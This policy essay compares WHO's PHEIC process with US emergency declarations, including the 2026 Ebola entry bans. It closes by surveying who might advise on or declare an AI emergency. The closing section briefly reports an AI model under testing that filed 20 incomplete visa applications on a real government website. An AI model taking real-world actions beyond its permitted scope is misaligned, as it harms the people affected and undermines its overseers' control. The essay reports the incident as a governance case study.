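Before Hargan acted, legal scholars disagreed about whether opioid addiction justified emergency powers. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014, Rebecca Haffajee, Wendy Parmet and Michelle Mello objected when the governor of Massachusetts used such powers against it. They wanted officials to reserve them for urgent, potentially calamitous dangers that ordinary procedures could not avert. Gostin, who had criticised WHO's delay over Ebola, argued with two colleagues in *JAMA* in 2017 that the government should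 declare the opioid epidemic a national emergency to release money and powers. The wording of the statute is consistent with both views.

Declarations for storms are much more routine. After Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, the President declared emergencies in Florida and Alabama on the 9th, and Kennedy declared public health emergencies there on the 13th. According to ASPR's *HHS Declares Public Health Emergencies for Florida, Alabama following Hurricane Isaias* (2026), Kennedy's declarations applied retroactively from 6 October in Florida and 7 October in Alabama. They mainly let HHS waive insurance rules for hospitals and clinics in the affected areas. The law requires both the President's and the Secretary's declarations for these waivers, and consulting an expert committee would only cause delay.

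### A border order without an emergency

Kennedy made no Ebola declaration under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act between the PHEIC of 17 May 2026 and 7 August, when ASPR's list stops. News reports on the border order's renewals up to November do not mention one either. The government relied instead on section 362, which lets the CDC Director keep people out if a listed disease abroad creates a "serious danger" of its introduction and letting people in from the affected area would increase that danger enough to require suspending entry. Section 365 obliges customs officers to help enforce such an order.

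Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, signed the order on 18 May while also carrying out the duties of the CDC Director. The order barred entry to people who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, but exempted citizens, permanent residents, military personnel and some others (CDC, 2026). South Sudan had no confirmed cases, but Bhattacharya included it because it borders the affected areas.

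On the same day, the CDC assessed the immediate risk to the American public as low. This is compatible with a "serious danger" because the CDC's regulation defines the phrase as the "probable introduction of one or more persons" able to transmit the disease. A single infected traveller is enough, even if hospitals could easily prevent further spread. The order's reasoning was that the virus can take 21 days to cause symptoms, so airport checks would miss people who had only just caught it. It also acknowledged that infected people do not spread the virus until they have symptoms.

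Bhattacharya consulted the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal departments, but the order mentions no outside experts. He wrote that 30 days was "the minimum amount of time necessary" for the CDC to assess the risk fully, and he invited public comments while the order was in force. Tedros had also acted before taking advice, but his committee met two days later.

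Four days after the first order, the Assistant Secretary for Health signed an amended one that also covered lawful permanent residents (green card holders). The government had removed their exemption from the underlying regulation. The notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's daily journal, reports that the next version of the order drew five comments. Three asked the CDC to let permanent residents return under the same screening as citizens, and two asked it to consider Uganda separately.

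The CDC changed nothing and answered that the exemption was "outside the scope" of the order because the regulation no longer provided for it. That answer is legally tidy but unsatisfying, since the same department had just rewritten the regulation. The CDC gave a fuller answer on Uganda, saying that the outbreak crossed borders and that one rule for the region was easier to administer.

IANS's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026) reports that in November the CDC answered more comments, this time on the regulation itself. Some commenters had asked it to assess travellers individually, by where they had been and for how long. The CDC accepted that this could separate people with different levels of exposure, but said it would be harder to do with its existing staff.

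The order has outlasted its original justification. *US bars travellers from 3 African countries under renewed Ebola order* (Dada, 2026) lists 30-day renewals on 21 June, 13 July, 12 August, 11 September and 11 October. The first 30 days were meant to be the minimum for a comprehensive risk assessment, which was still under way in October. The order of 10 November runs to 10 December, according to *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and the rule on permanent residents now runs to 25 May 2027.

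Uganda stayed on the list after its outbreak had ended. Kenya was not on it, although a man who had travelled from Congo through Uganda died of Ebola in Kenya in early October, according to *US bars travellers from 3 countries for 30 days amid Ebola concerns* (2026). The CDC used his journey to show how quickly the virus could cross borders. By that reasoning Kenya might have belonged on the list too, but one imported case is weak grounds for barring travellers from a whole country. Published criteria for adding and removing countries would have made either choice easier to defend.

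The government has gone further and restricted its own citizens. *Trump to American travelers* (2026), a hostile article on a New Jersey news site, quotes CDC guidance that travellers who had been in Congo within the previous 21 days, including Americans, "will not be allowed to board commercial flights with U.S. destinations". The CDC's regulation exempts citizens from orders under section 362, so the boarding ban must rest on some other power. IDSA Reporter's *CDC orders Ebola travel attestations for US flights* (2026) reports that in October the CDC issued a separate order requiring attestations about travel for flights to the United States, and that this order covers citizens, foreigners and flight crews.

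For the cruise-ship hantavirus outbreak, Kennedy issued a PREP Act declaration covering one drug, but ASPR's list shows no section 319 declaration.

In June 2026 HHS also announced the end of the emergency use declarations for COVID-19. Those for medical devices will end after 180 days and those for drugs and biological products after a year (Rhoades and Valcarcel, 2026, *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations*). Kennedy said the decision would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted". By then the powers had lasted more than six years, including three years after the section 319 emergency ended. The long notice is sensible because manufacturers need time to apply for ordinary approval, but it also shows how hard it is to withdraw emergency permission once an industry relies on it.

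### Who advises, and who can dismiss the advisers

The Secretary's main source of advice is the CDC, whose staff track outbreaks and assess their risk. They are civil servants who work under political appointees. Susan Monarez, whom the Senate confirmed as CDC Director in July 2025, lost her job less than a month later. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve vaccine recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists without cause. Kennedy disputed her account. Whichever account is right, the Secretary must consult "such public health officials as may be necessary" before declaring an emergency, and those officials may know that Monarez lost her job after the dispute.

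The public may never learn what the CDC's own experts think. In October 2020 the Associated Press reported, based on a leak, that CDC scientists had opposed the border order issued that March because they saw no evidence that it would slow the coronavirus, and that Vice President Mike Pence had told the agency to issue it anyway. If a WHO committee had held that view, its published statement would probably have recorded it.

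The National Biodefense Science Board advises the HHS Secretary on preparing for outbreaks and for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, but no law requires the Secretary to consult it before declaring an emergency. In October 2026, with Ebola still spreading in Congo, ASPR (2026) was inviting applications for the board until 22 November. The Secretary appoints all 13 members, who by design include people from the drug, biotechnology and medical device industries. The H1N1 controversy suggests that including industry members would draw criticism if the board advised on declarations, though the public would at least know who the members were.

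The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest, and two days later he named eight replacements. The committee doesn't advise on emergencies, but the dismissals show how little protection American advisers have. WHO's Director-General also chooses the members of his emergency committee, but the International Health Regulations limit his choice to experts on existing panels.

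American law has a strong safeguard on outside advice that WHO lacks. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees of outsiders to have a balanced membership, announce their meetings, normally hold them in public and keep minutes. The Act does not apply to groups made up wholly of federal officials. A Secretary therefore need not leave a public record when consulting only government staff, but would usually have to take advice from professors in public.

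The FDA authorised COVID-19 products both with and without a public committee meeting. On 28 March 2020 it authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine without one, and it withdrew the authorisation in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. In December its vaccine advisers debated the first COVID-19 vaccine on a public webcast and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The evidence for the vaccine was much stronger, so the better outcome cannot be attributed to the committee alone. Still, the meeting added little delay and let the public hear the dissenters' reasons.

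### What courts and Congress can do

Congress tried to keep courts from reviewing emergency use decisions by leaving them to the agency's discretion, and it barred courts from reviewing the Secretary's actions in issuing PREP Act declarations. Section 319 contains no such clause.

A lawyer challenging a declaration could argue that Congress has barred judicial review in other statutes but not in section 319, and that a court can at least check whether the Secretary consulted anyone. The government would answer that a court cannot review a decision when the statute gives it no standard to apply, and the undefined term "public health emergency" comes close to being no standard. The government has the stronger argument on whether an emergency exists, but the challenger has the stronger one on whether consultation took place. No court appears to have set aside a section 319 declaration. Few people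 would have grounds to sue, because a declaration mostly releases money and relaxes rules.

Courts have examined border orders more closely because these orders harm identifiable people. The CDC issued its March 2020 order for 30 days, under the same sections as the Ebola order, but it lasted until May 2023. In March 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could use it to expel migrants, but not to places where they would face persecution or torture. That November a federal judge struck down the policy as arbitrary, partly because the CDC had not properly considered less harmful alternatives.

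Other judges made the policy harder to end. In May 2022 a federal court in Louisiana stopped the CDC from lifting the order because it had not first invited public comment, and in December the Supreme Court kept the policy in place while it considered the case. A court may therefore restrain an official for giving up a power too quickly as well as too slowly. The CDC's comment periods and written replies on Ebola may partly result from this litigation.

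The Supreme Court has been stricter about the limits of health powers. In August 2021, it voted six to three to block the CDC's ban on evicting tenants during the pandemic. The majority thought a law on measures such as fumigation and pest control could not support so broad a policy. The justices did not question that there was an emergency, so an official's judgment that one exists seems much less likely to be overturned in court than the measures the official then takes.

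Congress has little direct control over declarations made under section 319. It receives a notice, but the section gives it no procedure for cancelling a declaration. The National Emergencies Act provides such a procedure for emergencies declared by the president, and Congress used it to end the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023. In January 2023 the House passed a bill to end the section 319 emergency as well, but it never became law, and the Secretary let the declaration run until May.

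### Speed and accountability without a committee

The United States did not declare an emergency before WHO in any of the outbreaks in the table, even though a Secretary can declare one without convening a committee. Secretaries declared H1N1 and COVID-19 emergencies a day after WHO, and an mpox emergency 12 days after. The comparison is a little unfair, since WHO must look for international spread while a Secretary mostly considers danger at home. But if convening experts had been the main cause of delay, the United States should have declared first at least once.

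Under the law, the Secretary can act very quickly when a threat is obvious. Becerra declared an emergency in Florida on 26 September 2022, two days before Hurricane Ian struck. He could probably act that early because forecasters had already given a clear public warning, which he didn't need a committee to interpret. An unfamiliar virus in a distant city comes with no such warning, so even a Secretary without a committee has to wait for someone to judge what the early cases mean.

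The American system has an advantage in accountability because it is clear who is responsible. Tedros could point to his committee over Ebola in June 2019, but a Secretary has no such committee and answers to a President who can dismiss him and to congressional committees that can question him in public. Accountability is weaker under an acting Secretary, whom the Senate has not confirmed for the post, and acting Secretaries declared both the H1N1 and opioid emergencies.

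The advantage shrinks when the Secretary does nothing. According to Mother Jones, the country had 5,412 reported measles cases in 2026 by mid-November, the most since 1991, and ten people had died. The Pan American Health Organization withdrew its recognition that the United States had eliminated the disease. ASPR's list of declarations, which runs to 7 August, has no section 319 declaration for measles. Secretary Kennedy may have had good reasons not to declare an emergency, since a licensed vaccine already exists and the CDC had sent $100 million to state and local health departments. But he did not have to publish his reasons, and no outside body was responsible for asking him for them.

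WHO has the same gap until the Director-General convenes a committee, but it then publishes the committee's reasons even if the committee advises against declaring an emergency. The United States could get much of this benefit, and still leave the decision with the Secretary, if each determination named the officials consulted, summarised their advice and explained any departure from it. This would delay an urgent declaration by hours at most, and a paragraph would be enough for a hurricane. A similar note would be more valuable when the CDC advises a declaration and the Secretary refuses, but it would be much harder to persuade any Secretary to publish one.

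## Do committees apply the criteria consistently, and what does a declaration change?

WHO publishes its committees' reasons, whereas an American Secretary can declare an emergency in one sentence. Researchers have used the published reasons to check whether the committees follow the definition of a PHEIC, and have found that the reasons vary a good deal from one outbreak to the next. There is much less research on what a declaration achieves, and most of the benefits that officials credit to it are hard to separate from the effects of the outbreak itself.

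### Sixty-six statements and three conditions

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examines the 66 statements that WHO published after every committee meeting from 2009 to January 2020. The statements cover nine events, and 22 of them concern polio. For each statement, the study records which of the three conditions in Article 1 the committee relied on and how it worded the point, along with other considerations such as mass gatherings or gaps in knowledge about a virus. It leaves out press conferences because their content depended on journalists' questions.

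They found "considerable inconsistency". Zika is the clearest case. In February 2016 the committee advised a PHEIC in a statement that mentioned none of the three conditions. It did not indicate that the apparent link between Zika and neurological disorders had been extraordinary until November, at its last meeting on Zika.

Committees called H1N1 and Zika extraordinary partly because little was known about the viruses. No committee used the word for MERS or, by January 2020, for COVID-19, although both were caused by new viruses. The polio committee treated the hajj as a reason to continue its emergency. The MERS committee did not count the hajj towards the risk of international spread, even though it takes place in Saudi Arabia, where MERS was most common. For H1N1, polio and West African Ebola, the need for international coordination was enough. For the short Ebola outbreak of 2018, the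 committee advised against a PHEIC because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive".

Mullen and colleagues' comparison of Zika with yellow fever is weaker than it looks. For yellow fever, the committee saw a risk to other countries and a need for more international support but advised against a PHEIC. This advice was not contradictory, because all three conditions must hold, and an old disease with an effective vaccine may not be extraordinary. The researchers also looked for a finding that a coordinated response was "required", leaving out the Regulations' word "potentially", as a WHO briefing had done in June 2019. With the correct wording, some of the refusals would look harder to defend.

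A statement that omits a condition doesn't prove that the members ignored it. The first H1N1 statement was 217 words long. Mullen and colleagues counted conditions that a committee had implied as well as those it had stated, and they recorded that the committee treated H1N1 as extraordinary. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) found no explicit mention of this in the same decision.

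This newer study covers 101 statements on ten events, up to November 2023, and confirms the inconsistency but also shows improvement. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three conditions at length. Some inconsistency remained. In January 2023 the COVID-19 committee wanted to keep the PHEIC partly to "maintain global attention", which is not one of the conditions, and the mpox committee did not go through the conditions again when it advised ending the mpox emergency. One researcher coded all the statements, so the finer distinctions are somewhat uncertain, but the change in length and structure is clear.

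Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott had called for more openness in a 2019 article in *BMJ Global Health*, after the committee at first declined to recommend declaring an emergency over Ebola in Congo. The longer statements meet part of that demand, but WHO has still not published a rule on whether a committee needs consensus or unanimity, or on how it resolves disagreements.

Mullen and colleagues wanted WHO to write guidelines on each condition, and committees to state whether the event met each one and on what evidence. They also wanted lawyers on the committees, which had never included a specialist in global health law. WHO's legal staff already brief the members, but an independent lawyer might have noticed the missing "potentially" in 2019. Mullen and colleagues also recommended that members ignore the political and social consequences of a declaration, a rule that would have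 removed the main argument against declaring in June 2019. It would be hard to enforce, since doctors who expect a border closure to cause deaths will probably let that influence them whether or not they write it down.

### How long each declaration took

The length of a delay depends heavily on the starting date. The table measures each delay from the first report to reach WHO, whether or not it was a formal notification, and gives at least one alternative starting date for each case.

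| Emergency | First report to WHO | Report to first meeting | First meeting to PHEIC | Total | Counting from another date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 | 12 April 2009, from Mexico, on an outbreak in Veracruz | 13 days | Same day | 13 days | 7 days from the first US report, on 18 April |
| Ebola, West Africa | By 23 March 2014, when WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea | 136 days | 2 days | 138 days | 136 days from Guinea's formal notification, on 25 March; more than seven months from the first infections, in December 2013 |
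| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018, from Congo | 77 days | 273 days | 350 days | 33 days from 14 June 2019, when the committee accepted that the disease had crossed a border |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019, from several sources | 22 days | 8 days | 30 days | 53 days from the first known case, on 8 December |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022, from the United Kingdom | 47 days | 30 days | 77 days | Almost five years from the start of Nigeria's outbreak, in September 2017 |
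| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026, on an unidentified disease in Ituri | No meeting before the PHEIC | – | 12 days | 2 days from Congo's declaration of an outbreak, on 15 May |

The December 2013 date comes from Abeysinghe's *Action and Inaction*, which compares WHO's responses to H1N1 and Ebola. The December 2019 date comes from Maffioli's *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (2020).

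In 2009 most of the time went on working out that illnesses in Mexico and California had the same cause. The committee met by telephone within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. In West Africa nearly all the delay came from waiting to convene the committee. In eastern Congo it came from the committee's advice and Tedros's acceptance of it. For COVID-19, WHO spent three weeks on verification and convening, and another eight days passed after the first meeting. For mpox, Tedros took 47 days to convene the committee, and its first advice added another month. In 2026 the longest delay came before the first report.

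The fairest starting point for measuring delay would be the day an event first met the definition, but people disagree about that day. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* dates it to March 2014 for West Africa, which makes the whole delay WHO's fault. Anyone who thinks that a small, apparently shrinking outbreak in Guinea was not yet extraordinary would pick a later date and blame WHO less. For COVID-19, the Independent Panel chose 22 January, which gives a delay of eight days.

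In 2018 Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the delays over H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika in the *American Journal of Public Health*. They concluded that slow mobilisation caused more delay than poor surveillance. In their three cases the world reacted faster when the disease was new or when Americans were infected, but not when the outbreak was more severe. They offered these patterns as hypotheses, and three cases can't support more than that. In the 2026 epidemic, by contrast, most of the delay probably came before the first report. WHO acted 12 days after that report, when the virus had probably been spreading for about two months.

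Maffioli argued that COVID-19 drew a faster response than Ebola because of China's weight in the world economy. The gap between 30 days for COVID-19 and 138 for Ebola is consistent with that, but a respiratory virus also spreads faster than Ebola, and by 2020 WHO had faced years of criticism for its slow response in West Africa.

### Money, research and domestic law

A PHEIC allows temporary recommendations and wider sharing of information, and it now also creates duties for WHO. Since September 2025, the amended Article 13 has required WHO to assess needs for medicines and vaccines and work to remove barriers to fair access. If countries ask, WHO must help expand production and share the technical files on a product. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, argue that these duties implicitly give WHO new powers, because it can't assess needs without information on what countries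 make and hold. The first PHEIC under the new text concerned a virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, so it has been a poor test of how these duties work.

It is harder to check whether declarations bring in money. A week after the July 2019 declaration on Ebola in Congo, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response, which had been badly short of funds. That is the best example of money following a PHEIC, but a sum of that size usually takes longer than a week to arrange, and the arrival of the virus in Goma would have alarmed donors anyway. Zhang and Guo think that the shortage before that declaration and the unequal supply of mpox vaccine after the 2022 declaration both reflect how little governments were willing to commit, whatever the level of alert.

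The same difficulty affects claims about research. Jee (2020), a member of the COVID-19 committee, wrote in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the PHEIC was to alert countries with weak health systems and let WHO support them. She then described WHO's plan of 3 February 2020, which made faster research one of its three main strategies. The plan is dated only four days after the declaration, so WHO's staff had probably begun it earlier.

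*How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* analyzes academic output around five PHEICs, excluding polio. This design can show that publications increase after a declaration, but not that the declaration caused the increase, because scientists also study a disease when it is spreading and frightening people. Comparing these emergencies with MERS, a new and deadly virus that never became a PHEIC, would be more informative.

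*A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states* (Wenham and Stout, 2024) gives a better measure of the effect on national law. Only 16 per cent of the countries referred to a PHEIC in their emergency legislation, while 37.5 per cent referred to a pandemic. (The abstract gives the sample as 28 countries, but the title is probably right, because 37.5 per cent is 18 out of 48 and not a whole number out of 28.) So in most of these countries a PHEIC cannot trigger anything automatically, and a minister has to decide to act on it. The difference may help to explain why the word "pandemic" prompted governments to act in March 2020, although a law can mention a term without making it a trigger, and most of the sample mentioned neither term.

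### Travel bans and Article 43

The best-documented reaction to a PHEIC is for countries to impose travel or trade barriers against WHO's advice. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that close to a quarter of countries did so during H1N1 and again during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. During COVID-19, the United States announced its ban on travellers from China a day after Tedros had advised against needless restrictions (Clift, 2020, *Does Restricting Travel During a Pandemic Work?*). Within months, 194 countries had adopted some cross-border measure, according to *Global coordination on cross-border travel and trade measures crucial to COVID-19 response*.

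Worsnop argues that a declaration may itself provoke barriers, because it publicises the danger without increasing the consequences of ignoring WHO's advice. Her 2014 data support this, but governments were also reacting to an epidemic that was growing quickly that August. The data do show that WHO's advice restrains governments very little.

Article 43 of the Regulations is meant to limit measures that go further than WHO recommends. A country may take such a measure if it protects health at least as well as WHO's recommendations would and is consistent with the rest of the Regulations. The measure must not restrict traffic, or intrude on people, more than a reasonably available alternative that would achieve the "appropriate level of health protection". The government must base it on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific guidance from WHO. It must also justify any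 significant interference with traffic to WHO, such as an entry ban, and review the measure within three months. A country that suffers from the measure can ask for consultations.

Each country sets its own "appropriate level" of health protection, which leaves a loophole. A government that will not accept a single imported case can say that airport checks are no real alternative, as the United States did in May 2026, and the Regulations provide no penalty if WHO disagrees.

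By late May 2026, at least seven countries had closed a border or barred travellers because of Ebola, according to press surveys by AsiaOne (*Ebola travel restrictions 2026*, 2026) and MyJoyOnline (*Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*).

| Country | Whom it barred | Start | Stated length |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most foreigners recently in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan; green card holders from 22 May | 18 May | 30 days, renewed since |
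| Bahrain | Foreigners recently in the same three countries | Announced 19 May | 30 days |
| Jordan | Travellers from Congo or Uganda, except Jordanians | 20 May | 30 days |
| Rwanda | Foreigners who had been in Congo in the previous 30 days | By 25 May | Not stated |
| The Bahamas | Residents of Congo, Uganda and South Sudan | 26 May | 30 days |
| Canada | Residents of the same three countries | 27 May | 90 days |
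| Uganda | Most people crossing from Congo; response teams and cargo exempt | 27 May | Four weeks |

Seven countries is far fewer than the quarter of all countries that Worsnop counted for 2014, but the surveys cover only the first ten days and only the measures journalists had found. MyJoyOnline attributes the measures to the PHEIC. That may be right for some of them, but the first American order also came three days after Congo announced the outbreak, so the outbreak itself may have prompted it. WHO, backed by its committee, recommended against refusing entry on 22 May. The Bahamas, Canada and Uganda acted after that, so the committee's support does not seem to have made the advice more persuasive.

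Canada's measures are awkward to defend under Article 43. Canada barred residents of the three countries but admitted its own citizens, permanent residents and some other foreigners who had been in affected areas, provided they had no symptoms and spent 21 days in quarantine. Quarantine was evidently an available and less restrictive alternative to barring residents. The government could reasonably answer that it had room to quarantine only so many people, but that doesn't explain why residence should decide who gets a place.

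In early June Tedros visited an isolation centre in Kampala and asked governments to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda. According to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), he said the country was reporting openly and the measures hurt its economy while doing little against the virus. He had also asked Uganda to reconsider closing its border with Congo. In October, after a traveller who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Nigeria, Uganda, which had itself faced restrictions, barred anyone who had been in Congo from transiting through the country (allAfrica).

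WHO opposes travel bans mainly because they punish countries for reporting outbreaks. Nitsan Chorev, a scholar at Brown University, told Devex that they would be "a major disincentive for countries to report". When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries quickly cut off travel, although the variant was already in Europe. No one knows how many outbreaks governments have hidden for fear of such bans.

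WHO's position on travel measures has a weakness too. Substantial evidence that travellers spread COVID-19 around the world led researchers to reconsider whether some measures can protect places with few cases. *Latest revisions to the International Health Regulations* accepts that evidence but blames uncoordinated and frequently changing restrictions for serious harm. It concludes that the 2024 amendments left the rules on travel, including Article 43, essentially unchanged. If WHO recommended specific measures for specific situations, governments might have less reason to ignore its advice altogether. By November 2026, WHO had started to do this for Ebola by advising targeted screening.

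### A lower alert, or a higher one

Critics who blame these problems on a yes-or-no alarm have wanted a level below the PHEIC. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel proposed one in 2015, to involve other countries before an outbreak became a global emergency. According to Zhang and Guo, a Review Committee endorsed the idea in 2016, but WHO's later strategic plans left it out. The idea returned when the COVID-19 committee was divided in January 2020 and Tedros called for a "yellow light", as Health Policy Watch reported in *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say*.

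Pavone (2022), in a constitutional law blog post, thought COVID-19 had severely tested the all-or-nothing alarm and noted that the proposed reforms all aimed at earlier reporting and response. A committee that fears the consequences of a full declaration could issue a milder warning on weaker evidence and withdraw it with less embarrassment. Health ministries could tie modest steps to the milder warning, such as checking their stocks of protective equipment.

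Clare Wenham and seven co-authors made the opposing case in *Problems with traffic light approaches to public health emergencies of international concern* (Wenham, 2021). They concluded that the trouble with PHEICs was governments' refusal to act together on expert advice, not "insufficient gradients". The Review Committee on COVID-19 took much the same view that spring, according to Devex (2021), but wanted a new notice telling countries what to do about events short of a PHEIC.

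The record of early 2020 mostly supports Wenham and her colleagues. The few governments that prepared before the PHEIC needed only WHO's ordinary notices, and most others did little even after it was declared. An amber alert would have helped only a government that ignored the notices but would have acted on a formal warning, and nobody has identified such a government. WHO also tried a graded scale in 2009, with its influenza phases, and it caused more confusion than the PHEIC did.

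Zhang and Guo add that WHO already warns countries in stages, through a confidential website for governments and its public outbreak notices. They also reject regional alerts, which they think would split the world's response into blocs. Africa CDC's continental emergency over mpox doesn't support that concern so far, since Africa CDC and WHO ran the response under a joint plan.

Negotiators on the 2024 amendments considered a lower alert level. Zhang and Guo trace it from a "public health alert" in the early discussions to an "early action alert", defined as information and non-binding advice. The text sent to the Assembly reduced it to "enhanced action advice", and the adopted Regulations contain no lower level. The pandemic emergency, the highest level, was kept with minor revisions.

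The new level, a pandemic emergency, gave governments the criteria they wanted after Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic in 2020 without a definition in the Regulations. The 2021 Review Committee had observed that most countries greatly increased their efforts only after that announcement. The new level also uses the existing procedure, so one committee can advise on both levels at the same meeting. It may matter more once the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in 2025, is in force, because the agreement links the sharing of vaccines and technology to a pandemic emergency. Zhang and Guo describe the change as a "ratchet", in which a power that WHO improvised in a crisis becomes permanent law.

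The evidence that a higher level works comes almost entirely from March 2020, when hospitals were filling as Tedros spoke. Its definition also partly overlaps with that of a PHEIC, since both refer to spread to other countries, and this could add to the inconsistency that both studies of committee statements found. A higher level also doesn't help when a committee cannot agree on whether to raise any alarm, as happened in June 2019 and January 2020.

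The lower level may cause problems too. The 2026 Ebola epidemic did not meet the definition of a pandemic emergency, so it was still at the lower of WHO's two levels in late November, after more than 5,900 deaths in Congo. A minister who knows that a higher level exists might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the matter can wait.

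## Who advises and who could declare in an AI emergency today?

Governments have argued for years over whether WHO's emergency declaration needs an extra level, but they have created no equivalent for artificial intelligence (AI). As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom seems to define an AI emergency or name an official who would declare one. China probably comes closest. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI risks alongside epidemics and cyberattacks, but that mention doesn't give officials a test they could apply.

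Government institutes and private evaluators already test AI models, panels of scientists summarise the research, and a few laws oblige companies to report accidents. Presidents and ministers have general emergency powers that they could probably stretch to cover AI. But no procedure sends experts' judgment of a particular event to an official who must then decide whether it is an emergency.

### Who assesses the risk

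| Body | Role | Who picks the experts | Is the advice public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement with companies, advises ministers | UK government | Partly |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Tests models, writes voluntary guidance | US Commerce Department | Guidance yes, recent test results no |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research, about once a year | Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, with a panel that governments nominate | Yes |
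| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarises research once a year | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Yes |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | Advises the European Commission, can alert it to a dangerous model | European Commission | Members' interests must be public, alerts need not be |
| METR and other private evaluators | Test models by agreement with companies | The evaluators themselves | Often, within the limits of those agreements |

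All of these bodies assess or advise, and none can declare anything. The two international panels most resemble an Emergency Committee, since outside scientists sit on them and governments have a say in the membership. But both write long yearly reports, and neither has a procedure for judging a single event within two days. Bengio's group deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on its panel in early 2026, over American objections, and asked them for findings that do not prescribe policy.

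The government institutes could move faster, because their staff work full-time and sometimes test models before release, though they need the companies' consent for those tests. The American institute, CAISSI, is also struggling, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of particular systems. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

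Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the President might bring money and attention. The arrangement isn't unusual, since WHO's Secretariat also works for the official who decides. But at WHO an outside committee sees the Secretariat's assessment and publishes its own view, and no outside body does this for CAISSI.

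Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on AI, the EU panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if its experts suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The Commission may then open an investigation, but it does not have to act. WHO's committees have no such power, so its experts could not send an alert in June 2014, when staff were advising Chan not to convene a committee on Ebola. Each EU alert concerns the danger of one model, which may not be the best way to describe an emergency involving several.

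In the United States, one official already makes a formal judgment about AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, requires the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to determine which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This is stricter than section 319, which lets the health secretary choose whom to consult.

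The tests behind the determination are classified, so outsiders cannot check it. The determination also has little effect. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but the order rules out any mandatory licence. Under the order, the Director judges what a model could do but has no role in deciding whether something has already gone wrong.

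### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump did not specify the force's powers when he announced it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*).

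On paper, Trump's AI task force only advises. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* calls it "a group of advisers". Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the charter, reports that members will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". They report to the President and his chief of staff.

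Its leaders have nevertheless given orders. In October the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

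The order's legal basis is unclear. According to the White House account that Stan cites, the force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that two days later Clayton used the visa applications to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting. That suggests the duty to report did not exist when he and his colleagues announced it.

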